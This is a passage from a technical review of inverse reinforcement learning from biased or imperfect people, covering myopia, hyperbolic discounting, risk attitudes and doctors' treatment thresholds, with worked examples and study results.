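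Choosing the best settings after seeing the results is a bigger limitation. The rational person has only one setting and is compared with the best setting from each bias's whole range. With so much data, luck probably explains little of the difference. But the comparison supports only the claim that some degree of each bias helps, which is much weaker than the claim that people with the bias usually reveal more. It also provides little guidance on which degree to look for. An optimist's error depends on ω multiplied by the values at stake, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect on behavior as doubling ω. A setting of 3.16 therefore represents a different amount of optimism when the rewards are on a different scale.

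As in the two-action example, part of the measured advantage could also come from information that doesn't affect any decision in the same environment. A rational person behaves the same way whether the three rewarding states are all worth 1 or all worth 2, but an optimistic or Boltzmann-rational person may not. An observer who can tell the two cases apart gets a lower log loss.

### Holes in the ice

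Random environments make it hard to see why a bias helps, so Chan and colleagues ran the same comparison on a 5-by-5 grid adapted from Frozen Lake, a standard test problem. The person walks across ice toward one of two reward cells. Each step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips to one side. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10. Each reward cell is worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gives 25 candidate reward functions. Reaching a reward or a hole returns the person to the start.

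The results on the grid resembled those in the random environments, and here the reasons are visible. In the notation used here, (4, 1) means a reward of 4 in the first cell and 1 in the second. Under both (4, 1) and (4, 0), a rational person walks around a hole to reach the larger reward, so the observer can't tell whether the second cell is worth anything. A person with a horizon of 5 goes to the second cell when its reward is 1 but not when it is 0, so the observer can learn from their impatience that the cell has some value.

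Optimism helps an observer distinguish a different pair of rewards, (4, 1) and (1, 4). Next to a hole, the rational person steps directly away from it in both cases, because walking past a hole carries about a 10 percent chance of slipping in, for an average loss of about 1, and no reward is larger than 4. An optimist with ω = 3.16 sees almost no danger. When an outcome is worse by 10, this degree of optimism shrinks its perceived odds by a factor of more than 10 trillion. The optimist therefore heads straight for the larger reward, up in one case and down in the other, which shows the observer where it is. Their actual chance of slipping is the same as anyone else's, so this behavior is worse for them even though it tells the observer more.

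The rational policy is the same for (1, 1) and (4, 4), but Boltzmann-rational behavior differs between them, even at β = 100, because mistakes become rarer as the rewards grow.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found a similar gain from simulated people who are still learning what they like. They used an icy grid of the same size, with 25 candidate rewards. The simulated learner started with no idea what anything was worth and updated their estimates after each trip. An observer who knew the update rule learned more from this person than from an experienced Boltzmann-rational person when β was 2, but less when β was 10.

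A smaller example from the same study shows why. One action leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the choice makes no difference, and an experienced person's choices reveal nothing. A learner who gets a banana becomes more likely to repeat the action if they like it and more likely to switch if they don't, so an observer can infer the preference from the change in behavior. This result supports the idea that imperfect behavior can be informative, but it isn't an independent replication, because Chan worked on both studies and the comparison is with a noisy person rather than a perfectly rational one.

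### Three short-sighted drivers

The third experiment uses the driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane without slowing down. The cars' positions and speeds vary continuously, so solving the Bellman equation exactly is impractical. Instead, the simulated driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again, a method called model predictive control. Chan and colleagues tested planning horizons of 3, 5 and 7 steps, and the observer was always given the correct horizon.

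They inferred the reward in two ways. The first applies an approximate version of Bayes' rule to four candidate speed weights, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The second is continuous inverse optimal control, a method by Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun that searches for the weights on all the features that best fit the observed trip. Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of the estimated weights match those of the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. The return is the true reward a car would collect by following the estimated weights, on a scale where 1 is the best trip and 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed.

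| Planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

At a horizon of 7, the log loss is almost the same as the prior's 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers with this horizon merge between the two cars similarly at all four weights. Drivers with shorter horizons go off the road to overtake if their speed weight is high enough, and otherwise merge.

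The observer probably learned little from the drivers with shorter horizons beyond whether they overtook, since that information alone nearly accounts for the log losses. Suppose the two highest weights lead to overtaking and the two lowest to merging. An observer who notices only the maneuver is left with two candidates and a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693, close to the 0.690 for a horizon of 3. If only the highest weight leads to overtaking, the observer identifies it in one case out of four and is left with three candidates in the others. The average log loss is then ¾ ln 3, or 0.824, which matches the figure for a horizon of 5.

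This makes the result depend heavily on the four weights the researchers happened to choose. If all four had been too low to make a short-sighted driver overtake, the advantage of a short horizon would largely have disappeared. The experiment shows that myopia can make two plausible rewards produce visibly different behavior, but with only four candidates it can't show how often this would happen.

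The log losses also depend on an observation model that Chan and colleagues had to invent. Their simulated driver plans without randomness, so its planning gives no probability of a mistake to use in Bayes' rule. They assumed that a trip becomes less probable the further its features are from those of the trip a driver with weight θ would make. How quickly the probability falls is a modeling choice, and it matters most for the driver with a horizon of 7, whose four merges are similar but not necessarily identical. An observer who assumed less noise might have told them apart.

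The second method's search for the best-fitting weights can get stuck at a poor answer, so Chan and colleagues started it at the true weights. A real observer couldn't do this, and a search that hardly moves from there will look very accurate. The low similarity at a horizon of 7 is more convincing, because the search ended far from the true weights despite starting at them. Each row also rests on a single true reward function, with a speed weight of 1. The best return came at a horizon of 5, although the weights were more accurate at 3, so a better estimate of the reward did not always produce better driving.

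Even the most far-sighted of these drivers is only a proxy for a rational one, because its horizon of 7 steps, at 0.1 seconds each, covers just 0.7 seconds of simulated time. The experiment therefore compares three degrees of short-sightedness and does not show what the observer would have learned from a driver who planned the whole maneuver.

### From simulated people to real ones

An observer of real people would not know a single, exact planning horizon for them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function for several policies that plan to different depths (2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway), then learns how to mix these policies in each situation. It correctly predicted 65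 percent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 percent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method that assumes people plan without a limit.

Kim and colleagues fixed the possible planning depths in advance, so their study doesn't establish how far ahead people look, but it does suggest that the depth changes from moment to moment. They could check whether their model predicted what people did next, but not whether the inferred reward was the one those people had. The same problem led Chan and colleagues to use simulations.

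Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from small artificial environments and call for studies with real people. Nobody seems to have tested the known-bias result with real people since. Other researchers nonetheless cite it as established, for example in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Waning interest may partly explain the lack of follow-up. Chan writes in his 2026 retrospective that researchers have largely abandoned the formal study of reward learning, and that the related framework he had worked on proved too hard to apply to large models.

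The nearest thing to a follow-up is *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, which reuses the altered equations for myopia, extremal bias and optimism. Its simulated people navigate grids of colored cells and are Boltzmann-rational about their distorted values, so they are both biased and noisy. One observer knows the bias exactly, as in the earlier experiments, but the study compares it with observers who don't. It therefore measures the benefit of knowing about a bias rather than of watching someone who has one. The paper leaves the question of which biases keep the reward identifiable to future work.

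## What short-sightedness and risk attitudes reveal and conceal

In the simulations, some myopia helped the observer, while extreme myopia hid the reward completely. A choice between two options shows how one bias can do both. At some value of the reward, the person is indifferent between the options. They choose one option above that value and the other below it, so a single choice shows the observer only which side the reward is on. A bias moves this point of indifference, which helps if the rewards the observer considers possible lie on both sides of the new point, and hurts if they lay on both sides of only the old one.

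### A near reward and a far one

Suppose someone can walk to a reward of r two steps away or to a reward of R ten steps away, but not to both. With a discount factor of γ, the near reward is worth γ²r to them and the far one γ¹⁰R. They go far when

R/r > γ⁻⁸

The threshold is 1.08 for a patient person with γ = 0.99 and 17.3 for a myopic person with γ = 0.7. Assume that both choose without error, and that the observer knows γ and has four equally likely candidates for R/r. The table gives the information, in nats, from one choice. Complete knowledge would be ln 4, or 1.386 nats.

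| Candidates for R/r | Patient person | Myopic person |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 20, 50 | Always goes far: 0 | Goes near for 2 and 5, far for 20 and 50: 0.693 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 3 | Goes near for 0.5 and 0.8, far for 1.2 and 3: 0.693 | Always goes near: 0 |

Which of the two people makes the more informative choice depends on the list. With the first list, the myopic person's choice removes half of the observer's uncertainty (one bit out of two), and the patient person's removes none. With the second list, the results are reversed.

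If q is the observer's probability that R/r is above the person's threshold, the observer learns an average of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) nats from the choice. This is largest when q is one half, so a choice is most informative when the person's threshold splits the observer's beliefs evenly. For the first list, any γ between about 0.69 and 0.82 puts two candidates on each side. Above 0.92 the person always goes far and below 0.61 they always go near, so the observer learns nothing. Information therefore rises and then falls as the person becomes more myopic. This pattern fits Chan and colleagues' simulations, where extreme settings did badly, but the simulated people made many linked choices, and this example is too simple to prove that the cause was the same.

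The observer can also move the threshold by changing the distances. With γ = 0.7, the threshold is 4.2 when the far reward is four steps further away than the near one, 17.3 when it is eight steps further and 35 when it is ten. With three choices at those distances, the observer could distinguish all four values in the first list. The patient person's threshold only moves from 1.04 to 1.11 over the same range. To raise it to 17.3, the observer would have to put the far reward about 284 steps beyond the near one.

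Adding noise blurs the threshold without removing it. If the person is Boltzmann-rational about these discounted values, every choice gives some information about R, and the most when the two options look equally good. But discounting weakens the effect of R on behavior. Raising R by 1 increases the patient person's log-odds of going far by 0.90β and the myopic person's by only 0.028β.

A short planning horizon conceals more than a low discount factor does. Someone who looks only five steps ahead counts the near reward r and ignores the far reward R, ten steps away, so they choose the near one whenever r is positive, even if R is a million. Someone with γ = 0.7 would walk the ten steps for a large enough R, so their choice always puts some limit on R/r. The first person's choices don't depend on R, so noise in those choices can't help an observer infer it either.

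A short horizon can reveal a small reward that a bigger one would otherwise overshadow, as it did on the icy grid that Chan and colleagues used. But a short-sighted person's behavior may reveal nothing about the larger reward. In another example on the same grid, a person with a horizon of 4 or less can see only one of the two rewards from where they start, so an observer who knows this learns nothing about the other reward from that trip.

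### When people change their minds

With a constant discount factor, the threshold for R/r stays the same as the person gets closer, because each step multiplies both values by the same amount. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and the threshold rises as the person gets closer. With k = 1, the near reward has a weight of 1/3 and the far one 1/11, so the person prefers the far reward if R/r is above 3.67. If they could put off choosing until the near reward was in front of them and the far one eight steps away, the threshold would be 9. Someone with R/r = 5 would therefore prefer the far reward at first and the near one later. The economist Robert Strotz studied such preference reversals in 1955, and constant exponential discounting is the only kind that rules them out.

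The person's next action depends on whether they foresee the reversal. A naive person plans as if their present preferences will last, while a sophisticated person predicts the change and plans around it.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, joining and exercising looks worthwhile at the start:

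−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. The naive person pays for the membership and never uses it, and the sophisticated person doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

An unused membership is a poor outcome for its owner, but it gives an observer good evidence of how much the owner values exercise. Suppose the observer knows the fee, the effort, and that the person is naive with k = 1, but doesn't know the benefit, b. Joining shows that −1 − 8 + b/3 is positive, so b is above 27. Going home instead of exercising shows that −16 + b/2 is negative, so b is below 32. A person who didn't discount at all would join and exercise whenever b was above 17, so seeing them do both would put no upper limit on b.

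Adding a second copy of the small reward three steps along the road to the large one has the same effect in the near-and-far example. The naive person sets off for the large reward if R/r is above 3.67. On reaching the copy, they can have r immediately or R in seven steps, and they stop if R/r is below 8. If the candidate values of R/r are 2, 5, 20 and 50, only someone with R/r = 5 sets off and then stops. The observer can now distinguish three patterns of behavior instead of two, and gains 1.04 nats on average. Without the copy, the person's choice would only separate 2 from the other three candidates, an average gain of 0.56 nats.

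A sophisticated person knows they would stop at the copy if R/r were below 8. If there is also a twelve-step detour around the copy, they take it when R/r is between 4.33 and 8. Above 8, they take the shorter road because they know they won't stop, and below 4.33, the detour isn't worth the wait. The detour identifies R/r = 5 just as the broken plan does for the naive person.

Chan and colleagues' simulations, which found a gain from hyperbolic discounting, included none of this. Their altered Bellman equation gives each state a single value, no matter when the person reaches it, so the simulated person doesn't set off for one reward and then give in to another.

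Evans and colleagues did build reversals into their behavior model. Their observer considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how noisy they are, how steeply they discount, and whether they are naive or sophisticated, and applies Bayes' rule to all of these at once. In their main example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop near the end and goes in. Her route makes little sense for someone who simply wants donuts, because another branch of the shop is closer to her starting point. Beth takes a longer path to the café that avoids the donut shop.

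If Alice knows where everything is, her route has only two good explanations under the model. Either she is very noisy, or she is naive and gave in to temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop. For Beth, the café's value has to balance her discounting. If she valued the café much more, she could have taken the short path without risk, and if she valued it much less, she would have gone straight for donuts.

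Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that Alice or Beth knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. They then rated explanations for her route, giving the highest ratings to those about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

In the second experiment, judges without this background explained the routes in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. They suggested a false belief or a plain preference more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the closer donut shop was open. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation produces such routes only for a narrow range of preferences. This limits how much an observer can learn from reversals in practice. A reversal narrows down the reward because few rewards would lead to one, but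 for the same reason an observer who doesn't already know about the bias will find another explanation more likely.

A third experiment used three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. An observer who ignores temptation concludes that the person prefers donuts and dismisses the café trip as noise. The full model gave a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the café, and 54 percent of 50 judges agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That margin includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people reason like the model. The person was also fictional, so no one could check the inference against real preferences. The experiments show that the inferences seem sensible to people, but Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

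### What unlimited data about a biased person cannot settle

In these examples, the observer only had to choose from a short list of candidates or estimate a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate prove that without such restrictions, an observer generally can't work out the best policy from the behavior of someone who discounts hyperbolically, where "best" is judged by exponential discounting, as it would be for a patient machine acting on the person's behalf. This is true even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts and sees unlimited data.

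The near-and-far example shows how this can happen. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, is Boltzmann-rational about the result, and can't change course after setting off. Here are two possible pairs of rewards:

| Rewards | Near minus far, for the person | Near, for a patient machine | Far, for a patient machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 10, R = 5 | 10/3 − 5/11 = 2.88 | 9.80 | 4.52 |
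| r = 13, R = 16 | 13/3 − 16/11 = 2.88 | 12.74 | 14.47 |

The second pair of rewards adds 3 to the near reward and 11 to the far one. The person discounts each addition to 1, so the difference in discounted value between the options is the same in both rows, and the person's choice probabilities are the same for any β. A machine with γ = 0.99 should go near in the first case and far in the second, but watching the person make this choice, however often, can't show which pair of rewards is right.

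The general proof uses the same idea over a single step. Let d be the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 1/2 when k = 1. Suppose we add x to the reward for entering a state whose probability the person can influence, and subtract x/d from the reward for leaving it. With x = 10 and d = 1/2, the person gains 10 on entering and loses 20 a step later. They discount the loss to 10, which cancels the gain, so their behavior doesn't change. A machine with γ = 0.99 discounts the loss only to 19.8, so the state is worth 9.8 less to it than before. A large enough x with the right sign can change which action is optimal for the machine.

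For this to work, the change must not alter how actions compare at any earlier point. Skalse and Abate therefore choose a state that the person can't reach from any other state they can influence. Such a state exists in every environment where each episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the person's actions have any effect on where they go. The result holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people, whatever the true reward function, as long as d differs from the machine's γ.

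That last condition means the problem applies equally to hyperbolic discounters and to someone with a constant discount factor of 0.7. For the person with the constant factor, an entry bonus of 10 and an exit charge of 14.3 cancel out, while a patient machine calculates a loss of about 4.1. The machine could avoid the problem by adopting the person's discounting, but it would then also reproduce the choices that a patient version of the person would regret.

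The theorem is compatible with the finding that myopic people reveal more. Skalse and Abate show that for any reward function, some other possible reward function produces the same behavior but calls for a different policy. They don't say how plausible the other one is. If the observer already knows that r is 10, the pair (13, 16) is ruled out, and the Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities determine R exactly. The 64 candidates in Chan and colleagues' random environments need not include two reward functions that produce the same behavior but call for different policies.

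The better person to learn from can therefore depend on how much the observer already knows. With a suitable short list of possible reward functions, the myopic person may reveal more than the patient one. If the reward function could be anything, an observer who wants the best policy for a patient machine should watch a Boltzmann-rational person who is equally patient, because that person's behavior determines the policy without a list.

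Changing the environment can help here too. If both rewards in the example were one step closer, the gap would be 4.5 for the first pair and 4.9 for the second, so the person's error rates would differ. The two sets of distances give the observer two equations for the two unknown rewards.

### A sure payment or a gamble

Risk attitudes also shift the point of indifference. Suppose someone can choose between 4θ for certain and a gamble with equal chances of paying 10θ or nothing, where θ is positive. The gamble pays 5θ on average. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, takes the gamble whatever θ is, so their choice reveals nothing about θ.

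Now suppose the person is risk-averse and values an amount x at 1 − exp(−ax), with a = 1. This curve flattens as x grows, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The certain amount that this person considers as good as the gamble is

−(1/a) ln( ½ + ½ exp(−10aθ) )

| θ | Sure payment | Gamble, risk-neutral person | Gamble, risk-averse person | Risk-averse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
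| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.049 | Gamble |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.219 | Gamble |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.380 | Sure payment |
| 1 | 4.000 | 5.000 | 0.693 | Sure payment |

For small stakes the curve is almost straight, and the person behaves as if they were risk-neutral. As the stakes rise, the gamble's value to them levels off at ln 2, or 0.693, while the sure payment keeps growing. They switch to the sure payment at θ ≈ 0.082, so the observer can tell from their choice whether θ is above or below that value. A rational, risk-neutral person could not reveal this, because their choice stays the same when all the rewards are multiplied by the same number.

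As with myopia, the gain depends on where the switch falls. If θ could be 1, 2, 4 or 8, this person always takes the sure payment, so the observer learns nothing about θ. A much less risk-averse person, with a = 0.03, would switch between 2 and 4, so the observer could tell whether θ is in the lower or upper half of the list. The observer also has to know a, because behavior depends only on the product aθ. Someone who takes the sure payment may be facing large stakes or may be very cautious.

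An observer who can set the stakes could raise them until the person switches options. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) present a method for inferring risk preferences and test it on a grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers. They would like to design situations that draw out the most informative behavior, but they warn that people may refuse to take part if some options look too risky.

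This makes it surprising that prospect bias, which also transforms rewards nonlinearly, was the one bias that never helped in the random environments. In the gamble, it does reveal information about the reward scale θ. A person who values a gain of x at ln(1 + x) is indifferent between the gamble and the sure payment when (1 + 4θ)² = 1 + 10θ, which gives θ = 0.125. They gamble when θ is below that value and take the sure payment when it is above.

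Chan and colleagues don't explain the result, so this explanation is conjecture. They point out that a person with this bias plans optimally for the bent rewards instead of the true ones. In the random environments, the planner's behavior depends only on the ratios between rewards, and the logarithm brings these ratios closer to 1. Rewards of 1 and 4, for instance, become 0.69 and 1.61, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2.3. This makes the candidates more alike, so more of them may lead to the same best policy.

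The bending could also help the observer separate rewards that differ only in scale, but the opportunity is small. Rewards of 1 and 2 have a ratio of 1.58 after bending, and rewards of 2 and 4 have a ratio of 1.46. The two cases produce different behavior only if the agent has a point of indifference between those two ratios. The setting c, which weights losses more heavily than gains, has no effect without losses, so changing it could not have uncovered a better setting if none of the candidate rewards was negative.

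### Driving behind an erratic leader

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), studies risk attitudes in real people using a different model of risk. It assumes that a person considers a set of probability distributions over what might happen and judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. Someone whose set contains only the true distribution is risk-neutral, while someone whose set contains every possible distribution prepares for the worst outcome, however unlikely it is.

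This kind of caution doesn't reveal the scale of the reward. Suppose a person facing the gamble above thinks the chance of winning could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. If they judge by the worst case, they value the gamble at 3θ, so they take the sure 4θ whatever the value of θ. Risk aversion therefore reveals scale only when it changes with the size of the stakes. This kind of caution can still shift other points of indifference. If the prize were unknown instead, this person would gamble for anything above 13.3θ, while a risk-neutral person would do so above 8θ.

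Majumdar and colleagues asked ten people to play a driving game with a joystick, following another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the leading car made a random maneuver from a set of five. It kept its speed 65 percent of the time, moved sideways 30 percent, sped up 2.5 percent, and slowed down 2.5 percent. The participants knew the possible maneuvers but not their probabilities, and an on-screen timer counted down to the next maneuver.

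The researchers divided each two-second period into two phases to infer both what a driver wanted and how the driver viewed risk. Once the leader had made its move, nothing was uncertain until the next one, so they could use an ordinary method to infer the driver's reward function from the driver's reactions. They then used the driver's actions in the last 0.3 seconds before a move to infer the driver's attitude to risk. They started with every possible assignment of probabilities and used each observed action to rule some out.

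Some drivers dropped back just before each move and then caught up, while others stayed close throughout. Trained on one minute of driving and tested on another, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers, with up to about 30 percent less error. But for the ninth driver, its error was twice that of the risk-neutral model, 11.6 against 5.6. That driver's data had ruled out almost nothing, so the model treated the driver as someone who feared nearly everything. Because of this one failure, the average error across all ten drivers was almost the same for the two models, 5.85 and 5.96.

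*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with a steering wheel, pedals and a more realistic simulator. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30 percent chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or braking, and a 10 percent chance of changing lanes. The new model looked two of these moves ahead and allowed for noise in the driver's choices. It predicted the distance to the leading car better than a risk-neutral model for all ten participants, by 2.6 to 22 percent, and by about 11 percent on average.

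The risk-sensitive model improved most on the risk-neutral model for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. It inferred that this driver acted as if the leader would brake 50 to 85 percent of the time. It did worse than the risk-neutral model at a few moments when the cars were far apart, but better when they were close and a collision was a real danger. The two models performed about equally well for a driver who kept about three car lengths behind and showed no particular fear of the leader braking.

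These numbers may reflect beliefs as much as attitudes to risk. Nobody had told the participants how often the leader braked, so a driver who kept a long distance may have disliked risk or may have overestimated the chance of braking. The model does not distinguish between these explanations, so it can be used to predict the driver's behavior but not to decide whether to respect the driver's caution or correct a mistaken estimate.

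The experiments also measured only how well each model predicted driving, not whether it found the right reward function. Singh and colleagues did test this in a simulation where the true reward function was known, using a simpler version of the method that considers one decision at a time. After 200 demonstrations, its estimates of three reward weights clustered near the true values, even though it also had to learn the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

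With real drivers there were no true weights to compare against, and the assumed attitude to risk sometimes changed the inferred weights a lot. For the driver who stayed six car lengths behind, the two models inferred similar weights. For another driver, the risk-sensitive model put 64 percent of the weight on not falling too far behind, while the risk-neutral model put only 23 percent there and more on matching the leader's speed and not getting too close. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's following distance about 13 percent better, which is some reason to prefer its account of what the driver wanted but doesn't prove that account correct.

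## Recovering preferences from imperfect decision makers

The driving experiments could not show whether the inferred rewards matched the drivers' true rewards. For some simpler decisions, researchers have proved that an observer will recover what a person wants, even if the person chooses imperfectly. The proofs require the observer to know something specific about the person's errors, such as which information they ignore or how far their behavior falls short of the best possible.

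### A doctor's threshold

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies inverse decision theory, the task of inferring a person's preferences from yes-or-no decisions they make without being sure of the facts. Its main example is an emergency-room doctor who decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who isn't having one (a false alarm) or by failing to treat someone who is (a miss).

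Let c be the loss from a false alarm and 1 − c the loss from a miss, where c is between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two losses affects decisions, so we can scale them to add up to 1. A doctor who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm has c = 0.1.

Suppose that everything the doctor knows about a patient implies a probability q of a heart attack. Treating the patient then costs c(1 − q) on average, and not treating costs (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when

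c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q

Multiplying out gives c − cq ≤ q − cq, which simplifies to c ≤ q. The best rule is therefore to treat every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. The doctor with c = 0.1 treats anyone whose probability is 10 percent or higher.

An observer who can calculate q for each patient learns about c from every decision. If the doctor treats a patient whose q is 14 percent and sends home another whose q is 7 percent, c is above 0.07 and at most 0.14. In the example of the near and far rewards, the observer had to change the distances to test a different threshold. Here the observer can test a different threshold with each new patient.

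To find out how many decisions the observer needs, let ε be the largest acceptable error in the estimate of c, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. The observer needs to see one patient whose q is above c by no more than ε, and one whose q is below c by no more than ε. Let p_c be the density of patients near the threshold, so that each of these two bands contains a new patient with probability at least p_c ε. The chance that m patients all fall outside a given band is at most

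(1 − p_c ε)^m ≤ exp(−m p_c ε)

The chance that at least one of the two bands stays empty is at most twice this. Setting 2 exp(−m p_c ε) equal to δ and solving for m shows how many decisions are enough:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

The table uses δ = 0.05. A density of 1 means patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a density of 0.1 means close calls are a tenth as common.

| Density near the threshold, p_c | Decisions for an error of at most 0.05 | Decisions for an error of at most 0.01 |
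|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 369 |
| 0.1 | 738 | 3,689 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. In the last row, every patient is either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not. Every doctor with c between 0 and 1 then treats the patients who are having one and sends the others home, so the decisions provide no information about c.

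### Uncertainty is not irrationality

The doctor in this proof is perfectly rational. The doctor's choices reveal c because uncertainty forces the doctor to risk one mistake or the other. Rational choices do not reveal the reward when the same action is best under every candidate reward, and frequent close decisions prevent that.

If every case were clear, only irrational behavior could reveal c. A Boltzmann-rational doctor would sometimes send home a patient who was plainly having a heart attack, and the rate of such errors would depend on c. Laidlaw and Russell consider this unrealistic. They argue that uncertain decisions allow more believable errors, such as overlooking some of the evidence.

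The result requires the observer to know q for every patient. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice and that the observer would have to estimate q. The doctor must also weigh probabilities correctly, which people often don't do. The close calls that reveal the most about c are probably also the hardest for the doctor. An observer who gave the doctor only easy decisions would therefore avoid some errors but couldn't measure c precisely.

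An accurate estimate of c is useful for more than imitating the doctor. A hospital could compare it with medical guidelines on the two kinds of mistake, or estimate c separately for insured and uninsured patients to check whether the doctor applies the same standard to both.

### Doctors who ignore some of the data

A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and ignore the electrocardiogram (ECG). Laidlaw and Russell assume that such a doctor makes the best possible use of these two measurements. The doctor then treats a patient when the probability of a heart attack given blood pressure and heart rate alone is at least c. If the observer knows which data the doctor ignores, they can calculate this probability and find the threshold c as before. The formula for the number of decisions is the same, except that p_c is now the density of these less informed probabilities.

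For example, suppose a patient's blood pressure and heart rate suggest an 8 percent chance of a heart attack, but the ECG raises it to 40 percent. A doctor with c = 0.1 who ignores the ECG sends the patient home. An observer who knows the doctor ignored the ECG correctly concludes that c is above 0.08. An observer who thinks the doctor read it concludes that c is above 0.4, and so greatly underestimates how much the doctor cares about missed heart attacks.

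The theorem implies that ignoring data can even help the observer. Suppose a blood test shows with certainty whether someone is having a heart attack. A doctor who reads it is never uncertain, so their decisions reveal nothing about c. A doctor who ignores it still has to weigh unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack, and an observer who knows the doctor ignores it can find c. Ignoring the test is a real failing that harms patients, but it makes the doctor's behavior more informative. But ignoring too much data doesn't help. A doctor who ignored all of it would treat either everyone or no one, which would show only whether c is below the overall rate of heart attacks.

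If the observer doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, they have to work that out from the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this is possible under an extra condition, with a number of decisions of the order of

(α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + ln(1/δ)) / p_c

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the number of decisions needed grows. Halving the acceptable error ε doubles that number when the observer knows which data the doctor ignores, but can quadruple it when they don't. Laidlaw and Russell show that some cases do require this faster growth. The quantity d measures how many different patterns of decisions the doctor's possible rules could produce. It grows slowly with the size of the medical record. If the doctor uses only a few items, a record of 10,000 items requires only about twice as many decisions as one of 100.

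The extra condition is that when rules based on different data lead to the same decisions, a small change in c must not make them suddenly disagree. The parameter α measures the strength of this condition. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case that violates the condition, with two measurements that are always either both positive or both negative. One doctor has c = 0.4 and looks only at the first measurement, another has c = 0.6 and looks only at the second, and each treats patients when the measurement they look at is positive. The two doctors treat exactly the same patients, so no amount of data can show whether c is 0.4 or 0.6.

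### Why "nearly optimal" is too vague

Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can't identify c, even with unlimited data, by assuming only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best ones without saying how they go wrong.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients have probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and that all other cases are clear. The doctor treats patients at 0.4 and above. This is the best rule if c = 0.4. If c = 0.6, the doctor should send home the patients between 0.4 and 0.6, who make up 5 percent of the total. Treating a patient whose q is below c is worse than not treating them by c − q, which averages 0.1 for this group, so the doctor's shortfall is only 0.005 per patient. An observer who knows only that the doctor is within 0.005 of the best possible result can't rule out either value of c.

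Saying that the doctor ignores the ECG is more useful than saying the doctor is nearly optimal, because it predicts a particular rule for each value of c. Many rules can be nearly optimal for a given value, and the same rule can be nearly optimal for many values.

### Combining an expert with weaker demonstrators

An observer who knows a limit on how far someone's behavior falls short of optimal can still rule out some reward functions. The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with what the observer knows. When several people want the same thing, the observer keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of them.

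*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal expert with others who are worse. For example, a racing team can watch its professional drivers, test drivers and young talents. The observer knows an upper limit on how far each weaker driver falls short of the expert.

In the paper's simplest example, the optimal expert takes action 1 and a weaker expert takes action 2. The actions have rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's choice shows that r₁ ≥ r₂, which is true of half of all pairs of rewards. If the weaker expert's reward is at most 0.1 below the optimal expert's, then r₁ − r₂ is at most 0.1. Only 9.5 percent of all pairs satisfy both conditions.

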